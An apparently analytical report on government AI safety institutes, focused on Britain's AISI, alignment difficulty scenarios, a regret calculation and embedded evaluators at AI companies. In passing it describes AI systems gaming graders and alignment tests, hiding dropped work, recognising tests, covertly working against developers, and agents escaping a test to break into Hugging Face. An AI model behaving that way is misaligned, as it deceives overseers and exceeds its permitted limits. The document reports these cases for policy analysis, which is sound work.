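# Government AI safety institutes and state expertise as a hedge against uncertainty about alignment

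## What government AI safety institutes are and why they were created

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without any power to regulate them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions that had such an institute or something close to one by autumn 2024: Britain, the United States, Japan, the European Union, Singapore, France and Canada. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both names abbreviate to AISI. The American body is part of the Commerce Department and has had three names since 2023, so this report calls it "the US center".

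Governments created these institutes for several reasons. Nobody knows how hard it will be to make very capable AI systems reliably do what people intend, and one argument for the institutes is that a government with its own experts will be better placed however hard it turns out to be. Judging that argument takes some background on the technical problem and on what a government needs to count as expert.

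### Alignment and its unknown difficulty

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out afterwards what it has learned to aim for. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares people supervising a system more competent than themselves to a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

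Anthropic thinks this problem could be anywhere from very easy to impossible to solve, and divides that range into optimistic (easy), intermediate and pessimistic (hard) scenarios. A hypothetical system that manages a hospital's waiting list shows how they differ.

In an easy world, methods already in use are enough. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. When the hospital system is told to cut waiting times, it interprets the instruction as a sensible manager would and does not simply strike patients off the list. When it makes a mistake, its developers fix it and the fix lasts. The remaining dangers come mostly from people: someone uses an obedient system to attack others, an employer gives it a crude target, or automation disrupts the labour market and the balance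 of power between states.

In an intermediate world, the same system has learned to produce reports that look excellent to its graders, because training rewarded them. Where nobody checks, it drops the difficult cases without saying so. Ordinary testing misses this, but with enough sustained research people can build tools that catch it, such as other AI systems that audit the first one or instruments that read its internal workings. Alignment is achievable in this world if somebody does that research and the leading developers have time to apply it before they build a stronger system.

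In a hard world, the tools miss problems that exist, or they work on this year's system but fail on next year's, which is far more capable and plans in ways nobody anticipated. Anthropic defines its pessimistic scenario as one in which alignment is essentially unsolvable and people must not build very advanced systems at all. In its "near-pessimistic" scenario, halting development would give researchers more time. "Hard world" covers both scenarios because in each there may be no method that works in the time available.

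Anthropic points out that a world where alignment is hard may look like one where it is easy until very powerful systems exist. Good behaviour by present models is therefore weak evidence about which world we live in.

### Martin's ten levels

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, first sketched the range of how difficult AI alignment might be in an informal thread. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023), a LessWrong essay, turned the sketch into a scale. Martin defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to guide a system's behaviour, objectives and decisions well enough to contain the risks from unaligned AI. Each level corresponds to the method that would be just sufficient to align systems powerful enough to transform society.

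| Level | What would be enough | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: larger models do the common-sense thing unless someone gives them reckless goals | Easy |
| 2 | Careful human feedback across a wide range of situations | Easy |
| 3 | Human feedback plus feedback from other AI systems that imitate it | Easy |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: ways for AI to help people supervise work they cannot judge unaided | Intermediate |
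| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have helped to improve | Intermediate |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a model's internals for signs of deception | Intermediate |
| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems, to learn why they go wrong | Intermediate |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments come too late or are unsafe | Hard |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the technique behind all current frontier models | Hard |
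| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible in principle | Hard |

Beyond level 3 on Martin's scale, judging a system by its behaviour stops working, because a system that earns perfect marks from human graders has probably learned to predict what they want to see. Beyond level 7, capability jumps so suddenly that no method developed on weaker systems still works. In 2023 Martin placed the methods then in use on leading models between levels 2 and 3, and guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, needed methods at about that level. On this view, the task is to keep the available methods ahead of what the newest systems require.

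Checking whether a model is safe also gets harder higher up the scale, which matters a good deal for bodies whose main work is testing. At the low levels, a good score on an honesty test is roughly reliable evidence that the model is honest, but at the high levels, even a long and realistic simulation of deployment, backed by inspection of the model's internals, could wrongly suggest that the model is safe.

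Other researchers disputed the scale in the discussion below the essay. John Wentworth thought the order was wrong near the bottom, because training on human feedback might fail in worlds where plain instructions would still work. Such training rewards whatever looks good to a human, as with a well-known simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Joseph Bloom objected that much of the scale rests on conjecture about systems nobody has yet observed, and compared it to ranking diseases by how hard they are to cure before understanding disease. Martin largely conceded Bloom's point, but replied that the scale was meant to help people in governance and strategy orient themselves. It can do that for a ministry trying to plan, but its ten rows are not a measurement, and it gives no probability for any level.

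The uncertainty is awkward for governments because the right policy depends on how hard alignment is, and some strategies that would be necessary if it is easy would be disastrous if it is hard. If alignment is easy, Martin argues, resources should shift toward misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics. Intermediate cases call for a harder push on research and for measures that give the leading projects time to use it. If alignment is very hard, the priority is to show this convincingly enough to stop AI development.

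### Why governments knew so little

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and only a few companies build them. The companies' staff watch the training, run the internal tests and work with versions that outsiders never see. A ministry sees the finished product and what the company chooses to publish about it.

The British government described this gap when it set up its institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), only a few private organisations were then evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the companies that made them, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The department blamed the gap on technical complexity, commercial rivalry, legal obstacles and worries about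 safety. Developers had no clear channel for sharing information with the government, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell one another.

Working without the newest models hinders research more in AI safety than in most fields. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that some safety methods cannot be tried on small models. The company had a commercial reason to believe this, since the argument justified building large models in the name of safety. But if the claim is even partly right, a state laboratory that works only with small or old models is studying systems that differ from the ones people worry about.

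Complaints about the gap have continued. In September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in writing to the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what advanced models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The signatories wanted binding federal standards, so they had an interest in presenting the gap as large. They acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but in their view companies still decide how much to disclose. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that if governments have no visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

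### The 2021 monitoring proposal

The idea that governments should build their own expertise in AI is older than the institutes. Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, set it out in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. They began by pointing out that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they relied on occasionally convening experts, which was slow and haphazard.

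The proposal defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, for instance about how often a face recognition system fails on people of different skin types. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to detect changes. In one of the proposal's examples, a government that tracked both offensive and defensive uses of AI in computer security could notice that offence was advancing faster than defence and fund defence in response.

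Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both AI systems already in use and new capabilities emerging from research. They could point to a precedent for monitoring systems in use. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face recognition systems, found marked differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis. To track new capabilities, Whittlestone and Clark suggested following published research, standard tests and computing power. A language model's capability depends closely on how much computation goes into training it, so a government that knows who is using large amounts of computation has some warning of who will soon have a powerful model.

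They also argued that government should keep the core of the work in-house, even if universities and firms did parts of it. In-house teams would fit their findings to the decisions officials face. Their tools would be reusable and would leave the state less dependent on outsiders. The work would also create a group of public servants who understood the technology and could advise other departments on unforeseen matters. The later argument about uncertainty builds on this last benefit, because its value does not depend on predicting what the experts will be needed for.

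The pair predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to address, officials would be unpleasantly surprised and legislate in a hurry, and private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited themselves. The predicted surprise came with ChatGPT. Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" at the start of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's 2023 paper, and gave the new institute the mission of minimising surprise. The prediction about private measurement held up less well. Araujo and colleagues date the take-off of safety evaluation to late 2022 and early 2023, when it grew within industry but also at a few nonprofit research groups, which had no obvious commercial interest in the results.

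The institutes differed from the 2021 plan in two ways. They concentrated on the most advanced models, whereas Whittlestone and Clark had wanted to cover everything from biased image recognition to industrial robots and national competitiveness. AISI and the US center also set out to test models before release, which requires privileged access to companies' internal information. Whittlestone and Clark expressly did not seek such access; under their plan, a government would study what any customer could buy.

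### Five parts of state technical capacity

State technical capacity is a government's own means of understanding AI. It consists of staff, tools and computing power, access to models, access to secrets, and a route to decision-makers.

Staff are the scarcest of these, since most people who understand frontier models can work for the companies that make them. The early institutes still hired some prominent researchers. The US center recruited Paul Christiano, who pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) recruited Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop a safety method in which AI systems debate each other. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, with backgrounds in industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories. It also wrote its own testing software, Inspect, which others can use for free, and has priority access to public computing resources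 worth more than £1.5 billion.

Useful access to a company's models goes beyond what the public gets and comes before release, when a finding can still change what the company does. It sometimes extends to how the company builds and safeguards its systems, and AISI describes its own relations with developers in those terms. In Britain this access began as a voluntary arrangement, so its extent depends on negotiation.

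Governments can supply secret information that no university or charity can. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and much of that knowledge is classified. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made this a central reason for a state body, arguing that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security. A company can test its model against the open literature, but it may not know which answers would matter to a weapons programme.

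An institute needs a route to decision-makers, which is easy to overlook because it involves no technology. Suppose a well-equipped team receives a model three weeks before release and finds, using classified data, that it supplies a step that has so far stopped amateur poisoners. The team sends a careful report to an official, who files it for the next quarterly review. The minister could have called the company's chief executive or alerted the police, but first learns of the problem from a newspaper. Although the team had the staff, computing power, model access and classified data it needed, its work had no effect on the outcome.

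Whittlestone and Clark anticipated this problem. They wrote that their proposal could naturally fail if a government funded a "measurement body" that never quite connected to the parts of government that make decisions, and they advised starting with small projects that a particular official had asked for.

On paper, the AI Security Institute (AISI) now has a short route to the prime minister. The government lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung, the new Vice-Chair, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. At the end of November 2026, the institute's two directors wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which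 was public within a day. Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, a report for the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*, wrote that the letter had sent a chill down Burnham's spine. That establishes that the prime minister was listening, which is necessary for a change of policy but not sufficient.

AISI's contact with Parliament was slower. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later. An institute can have good access to some decision-makers but poor contact with legislators, who would have to pass any new law.

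### Capacity and authority

Authority is the legal power to require a company to hand over information, submit to a test, or hold back a product. A state can have this power without the expertise to understand an AI system, in which case its inspectors must take the company's word for what its tests mean. It can also have experts who know that a model is dangerous but, without legal authority, can only try to persuade the company to act.

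The British government chose to give AISI capacity but no authority. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not label any system safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. In October 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

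The EU AI Office is a regulator that enforces the European Union's AI Act, and CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* distinguishes it from the national institutes for that reason. The distinction is not absolute, because the Office also has an AI safety unit and represents the EU among the institutes.

A standards body specifies how others should run a test, what they should record, and what counts as a pass. An institute may contribute to these procedures, but it also does the testing. The two overlap enough that critics called the early institutes redundant, as Araujo and colleagues report, and the US center was itself founded inside NIST, a standards agency. An advisory committee brings outside experts together to give an opinion on evidence that other people have gathered. It has no laboratory and usually few or no staff. AISI also produces advice, and has an advisory board of its own,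 but it can base its advice on recent experiments by its own employees.

Araujo and colleagues see advantages in institutes having no regulatory powers. A body that can fine a company or block a product must be scrupulously fair and document everything, and its powers also bring political fights. Without them, the first institutes could stay small and fast. But Araujo and colleagues also make a point that weakens this argument. They say that being part of government probably helped the institutes get access to models, because companies feared stricter enforcement if they refused. The institutes' influence therefore rested, in effect, on laws that did not yet exist, and how long it lasts depends on whether companies continue to believe that such laws might come.

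Events in 2026 tested how much a government can achieve through technical capacity alone. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. If that account is right, Britain had some of the best-informed testers outside the companies but no say in whether its citizens could use the models.

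A month later, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, responded in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) by asking the AI minister what rules obliged companies to report such incidents. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering statutory requirements. AISI's researchers can help a minister understand what the agents did, but the government would need legislation to make companies report future incidents.

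## The argument that state expertise pays off however hard alignment is

A government has to decide what to spend on AI safety before anyone knows how hard alignment is, and much of what it could fund is very valuable at one level of difficulty but not at others. Research on new alignment methods adds little if present methods suffice, and may come too late if the problem is very hard. It can also backfire. In the discussion below the ten-level scale, Martin argued that when two techniques both fall short, the more sophisticated one can be worse, since it may reward a system for deceiving more skilfully. The argument for state technical capacity is that its value depends much less on how hard alignment is.

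### What "difficulty-agnostic" means

An investment is difficulty-agnostic if its value, meaning how much better things go with it than without it, stays positive and fairly steady across the easy, intermediate and hard worlds. Its value is fairly steady if the gap between its highest and lowest values across these worlds is small compared with the same gap for other things the money could buy.

Write *v* for the value in each world and *p* for the probability that someone gives to that world. The expected value is then

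*p*(easy) × *v*(easy) + *p*(intermediate) × *v*(intermediate) + *p*(hard) × *v*(hard).

This is a weighted average, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of the three values. Two officials who disagree completely about alignment can therefore differ over what the investment is worth by no more than the gap between those two values. If the gap is small, they know roughly what it is worth without having to agree on how hard alignment is. They may still disagree about whether to invest, because they will value the alternatives differently.

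Calling an investment difficulty-agnostic is a weaker claim than calling it dominant. A dominant option does at least as well as every alternative in every world and better in at least one, so anyone should choose it whatever they believe. A difficulty-agnostic investment pays off however hard alignment is, but it can still be second best in every world.

State expertise also differs from insurance, which pays out mainly in the bad case, because it is supposed to help whether alignment research succeeds or not. Preparing to halt AI development is more like insurance, since the preparations are close to useless if alignment is easy. In the strict sense, a hedge offsets a particular bet that its holder has already made, as when an airline buys contracts that gain value when fuel prices rise. A government that had staked everything on alignment research could hedge by preparing for a halt, because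 those preparations are worth most if the research fails. State expertise is a hedge only in the everyday sense of protection against being wrong.

Option value is the extra value something has because its owner can redirect it after learning more. A government team hired to test chatbots for bad medical advice could move to investigating runaway agents. Whittlestone and Clark appealed to option value in 2021 when they hoped for public servants who could advise on matters nobody had foreseen. But redirecting a team only helps if the government learns what it needs to know in time, and even if alignment is hard, it may look easy until very powerful systems exist. An investment can also be difficulty-agnostic without having option value, if it does the same moderately useful job however hard alignment is.

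### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a government can choose among three programmes that cost the same: funding targeted alignment research, building state technical capacity, or preparing for a halt by developing the legal powers, treaties and inspection methods it would need to stop dangerous development and confirm that other countries had stopped too.

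| Programme | Easy world | Intermediate world | Hard world | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted alignment research | 0 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| State capacity | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Groundwork for a halt | −1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice in the world that turns out to be real. If a government builds capacity and the world turns out to be hard, it gets 3 instead of the 9 that groundwork would have brought, so its regret is 6. This is the largest regret that choosing capacity can produce. The largest regret for research is 8, also in the hard world, and for groundwork it is 9, in the intermediate world.

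Using these values to make a choice requires probabilities. In a comment on Martin's essay, Stephen McAleese thought readers would understand their own views better if they assigned a probability to each level of the scale than if they gave a single probability of doom. Assigning probabilities to three worlds in the same way gives the expected values below. For example, the optimist's figure for capacity is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.2.

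| Belief (easy, intermediate, hard) | Research | Capacity | Groundwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 3.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Moderate (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 6.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Pessimist (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 3.6 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

Capacity has a steadier expected value than research or groundwork. It ranges only from 3.7 to 4.4, while groundwork's ranges from 0.6 to 5.6. Capacity also has the lowest maximum regret. Someone with no idea which world is most likely, who gave each a one-in-three chance, would choose it too, because its expected value would be 4, against about 3.7 for research and 3 for groundwork.

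But capacity scores highest under only one of the three beliefs in the table. The moderate gives up 1.8 points by choosing it over research, and the pessimist gives up 1.9 by choosing it over groundwork. People with a firm view about alignment difficulty may have good reason to spend their next pound on something else. A steady payoff also has no merit by itself. A programme worth exactly 1 in every world would be perfectly steady but worse than capacity in all of them.

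A government can also get much of the same protection by splitting its budget between research and groundwork. If benefits scale with spending, an even split is worth −0.5, 5.5 and 5 in the three worlds. Its maximum regret is 4.5, compared with 6 for capacity alone. So on these figures, a government that could split its money and cared only about limiting regret would put hardly any of it into capacity. However, the even split makes a small loss in the easy world, whereas capacity is worth at least 3 in every world.

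In practice the programmes depend on one another, though the comparison so far treats them as rivals. A ministry with no experts would struggle to pick good alignment research to fund, or to recognise when a halt was needed. Its experts may also help it find out which world it is in. If the moderate could learn this before spending anything, the best choice would be capacity in the easy world, research in the intermediate one and groundwork in the hard one, for an expected value of 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.6. The best available without that knowledge is 6.2, so perfect knowledge is worth 2.4 to the moderate. By the same calculation, it is worth 3.2 to the pessimist. No institute can supply perfect knowledge, and tests become less trustworthy as alignment gets harder, so the pessimist, who has the most to gain from knowing, is also the least likely to find out.

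### The premises of the argument

Assigning state capacity the values 4, 5 and 3 assumes what the argument has to establish. The full argument has six premises.

1. Expertise is useful in each world. Otherwise building it is a bet on one kind of world, like the alternatives.
2. It does no serious harm in any world. If an institute made a hard world worse, say by lending official reassurance to dangerous systems, and capacity scored −1 there instead of 3, its expected value for the pessimist would drop from 3.7 to 1.3.
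3. It takes years to build, so a government has to start before it needs it. If a minister could assemble a good team in a month, it would make sense to wait and see how hard alignment is.
4. It lasts. A team that a government disbands after a few quiet years is worth nothing when trouble comes.
5. It is cheap for what it buys. The example set the costs equal, but if capacity cost three times as much as research, the fair comparison would be with three times as much research.
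6. The state has to hold it itself. If a government can get the same help from a university, a charity or a contractor, the argument supports paying for expertise but gives no reason to create an institute.

An investment is difficulty-agnostic if it is useful, harmless and reasonably steady. The other premises are needed to conclude that a government should build an AI safety institute now and put its staff on the public payroll.

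It is hard to say how long state expertise has to last, because governments may not learn in an orderly way how difficult alignment is. In the same discussion of the ten-level scale, Mateusz Bagiński imagined alignment methods that seem to work even on systems well beyond human level. Around 2100, it gradually becomes clear that the methods did not capture what people wanted, but by then it is too late to withdraw the systems. A government in that scenario would have had decades of apparently good reasons to close its institute.

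### Whether the state has to hold the expertise itself

Until recently, a major argument for expertise inside government was that no one else had both the skill and the access. In late 2026, two of the leading AI companies began letting outside researchers work inside their offices. The best known are from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and looks for signs that the companies building them could lose control of them.

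The change followed a series of incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). By mid-October Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work, and a month later OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

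Apollo Research, a group that looks for signs of AI systems scheming against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external evaluators should work inside AI companies. Outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo argued that such tests could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before selling it, and many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model in use. Another problem is evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognizes that it may be in a test.

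This reasoning applies equally to governments. AISI and the US center built their reputations on pre-deployment testing, but an embedded charity may see things that a state laboratory testing a nearly finished model will miss.

The arrangements differ a good deal in what they let the assessors do.

| Assessor and company | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require some redactions |
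| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
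| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has already shown at Anthropic that an outside body can publish findings its host would not welcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Boero, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), stressed that the company has no veto over such findings. The company can still redact material, however, as EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

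A companion study published the same day as that review shows how much this can matter. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR reported that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep it out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a government that can protect secrets. A government with its own experts could read the evidence and form its own view. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second expert reading more valuable.

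OpenAI's terms are stricter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. It can ask for redactions, but Transluce may disclose whether they affected its conclusions. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce does not mention any government in the terms it lists.

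In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

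The terms have improved. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes from a year later, OpenAI could ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information but could not object to a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly what Apollo could not examine as essential to the deal.

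#### Independence and the power to insist

Gyges, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), rejects the comparison with bank supervision. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants.

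The point about revocable access is correct, but it applies almost equally to AISI, whose access is also voluntary. If Anthropic shut METR out, METR could tell the public, whereas if AISI were refused, ministers could ask Parliament to make access compulsory. That prospect gives a state institute some leverage that a charity lacks. Social ties are a problem for state bodies too, since they recruit from the same small community.

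Governments also have an advantage in funding. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants to guide outside assessors, including time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, as Constantin describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

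Whittlestone and Clark's warning that private measurement can be self-serving has looked better founded since autumn 2026. METR and Transluce are exceptions because neither takes payment from AI companies for this work, though both rely on them for free use of models or computing power.

#### What a government could buy

Governments already pay for some of this expertise. AISI is one of METR's donors, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on risks from loss of control. The expertise is good. According to METR's *Updates*, in October 2026 one METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses.

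The cost is also modest by the standards of public spending. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. A charity can publish without a minister's approval, and it does not close because of an election result.

A government could reasonably pay contractors to design tests, attack safeguards, study models' internal workings, and even put a team inside a company. Three things are harder to contract out. Only the state can make access compulsory. It also controls the classified knowledge that some tests need. It could clear a contractor to see some of it, but would then need people who understand both the secrets and the models to decide what to share. And only the state can act for the public on what it learns, by warning the police, negotiating with another country or forbidding a release.

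It is also hard for a government to judge the expert advice it buys. In a mature field it can rely on standards. An official who knows no engineering can still ask whether a bridge meets the code. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that loss of control has no comparable standards, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. When models score well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training just taught them to game the tests. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that others can check it. Where companies will not allow that, a ministry has to take the expert advice it buys on trust unless someone on its staff can follow the reasoning.

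The supply of outside experts is also limited. METR lists 27 technical staff, against more than 100 at AISI, and they serve the British government, the European AI Office and two rival companies. METR competes directly with the companies for talent, as elizabethbarnes explained in a forum post about the organisation. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a lack of money is probably not what keeps it small. If governments all tried to hire the same few dozen people in the same emergency, most would have to wait.

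So the premise is too strong, and the evidence supports only a narrower one, that a government needs enough experts of its own to decide what to commission, judge the results, handle secret information and advise decision-makers. It does not need to have all the expertise it uses in-house, and AISI, the best-known example of state capacity, does not try to. Nobody has established how many experts a government needs for this.

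An institute is also worth less under the narrower version, because its value is now measured against a world in which METR and its peers already exist. If a government could get half of the 4 points that capacity adds in the easy world by hiring those organizations, its own institute would add only the other 2.

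## The British institute from 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023 the British government employed almost nobody who had worked on frontier AI. AISI's history therefore shows how quickly a state can build expertise and how much of that expertise it controls. Britain pays AISI's staff and owns its software. But AISI gets access to unreleased models only when foreign companies agree, and in September 2026 the American government asked two of those companies to hold their models back.

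### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with initial funding of £100 million. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The government copied the design of the taskforce that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Besides safety, ministers wanted the new taskforce to strengthen British capability in foundation models and spread their use through the economy and public services.

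Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly called for AI companies to slow down, became chair in June. According to Hogarth, the science department then had one full-time researcher with a background in frontier AI. By September the body had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was concentrating on the risks of the most capable models. Its advisory board included senior national security officials and machine learning researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

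In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day a small group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release, though the agreement had no legal force. Sunak also used the summit to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the work on public-sector uses of AI and on British capability, which left the institute with testing and safety research.

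AISI's early history only partly supports the premise that state expertise takes years to build. Britain had a small team able to run experiments within about seven months of the first announcement, but took more than two years to reach 100 technical staff. Conditions were also unusually good: the prime minister took a personal interest, funding was available from the start, and hardly any other government was trying to hire the same people. A minister who began during an emergency would have none of these advantages, except perhaps the prime minister's attention.

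### What the 2025 renaming changed

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been part of its original interest in how AI affects society, along with subjects such as manipulation.

The government also added a criminal misuse team, which AISI would run jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its subjects included fraud, computer crime and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute was also to work more closely with the defence ministry's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

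The staff and leaders kept their jobs, and Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Dropping a subject was a change, but the research that bears on alignment stayed largely the same. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment among its research areas, together with control, meaning ways to oversee AI systems even if they are somewhat misaligned. It was also still studying whether AI systems could do their own AI research, copy themselves or evade human supervision. It had kept its work on how AI influences people's views and on helping society cope with widespread use of AI, but bias was not on the list.

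So the new name exaggerates the change. It could suggest that AISI no longer worries about AI systems escaping human control and deals only with criminals and hostile states. However, the list of subjects does not show how many people work on each, so AISI could have moved many of its researchers from alignment to computer security without changing the list.

### Recruiting specialists into the civil service

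AISI describes its design as "like a startup in the government". Civil service rules make this harder, because departments must normally appoint people on merit after an open competition, which can take months, and ordinary pay scales stop far below what AI companies offer.

AISI narrowed the pay gap by paying technical staff an allowance. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered the most senior researchers about £145,000 a year, made up of a base salary of about £69,000 and a larger allowance. The leading AI companies pay several times as much. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that AISI has nevertheless been effective at bringing top technical people into government. They point to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring and has described how it supports urgent recruitment of specialists for a government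 priority.

People who accept the lower salary presumably do so for other benefits of the job. AISI can offer them access to unreleased models from several rival companies, which no employee of a single company would have, as well as large amounts of public computing power and a chance to influence policy. If so, AISI's recruitment depends partly on its access to models, and if it lost that access for long, it could lose staff as well as test results.

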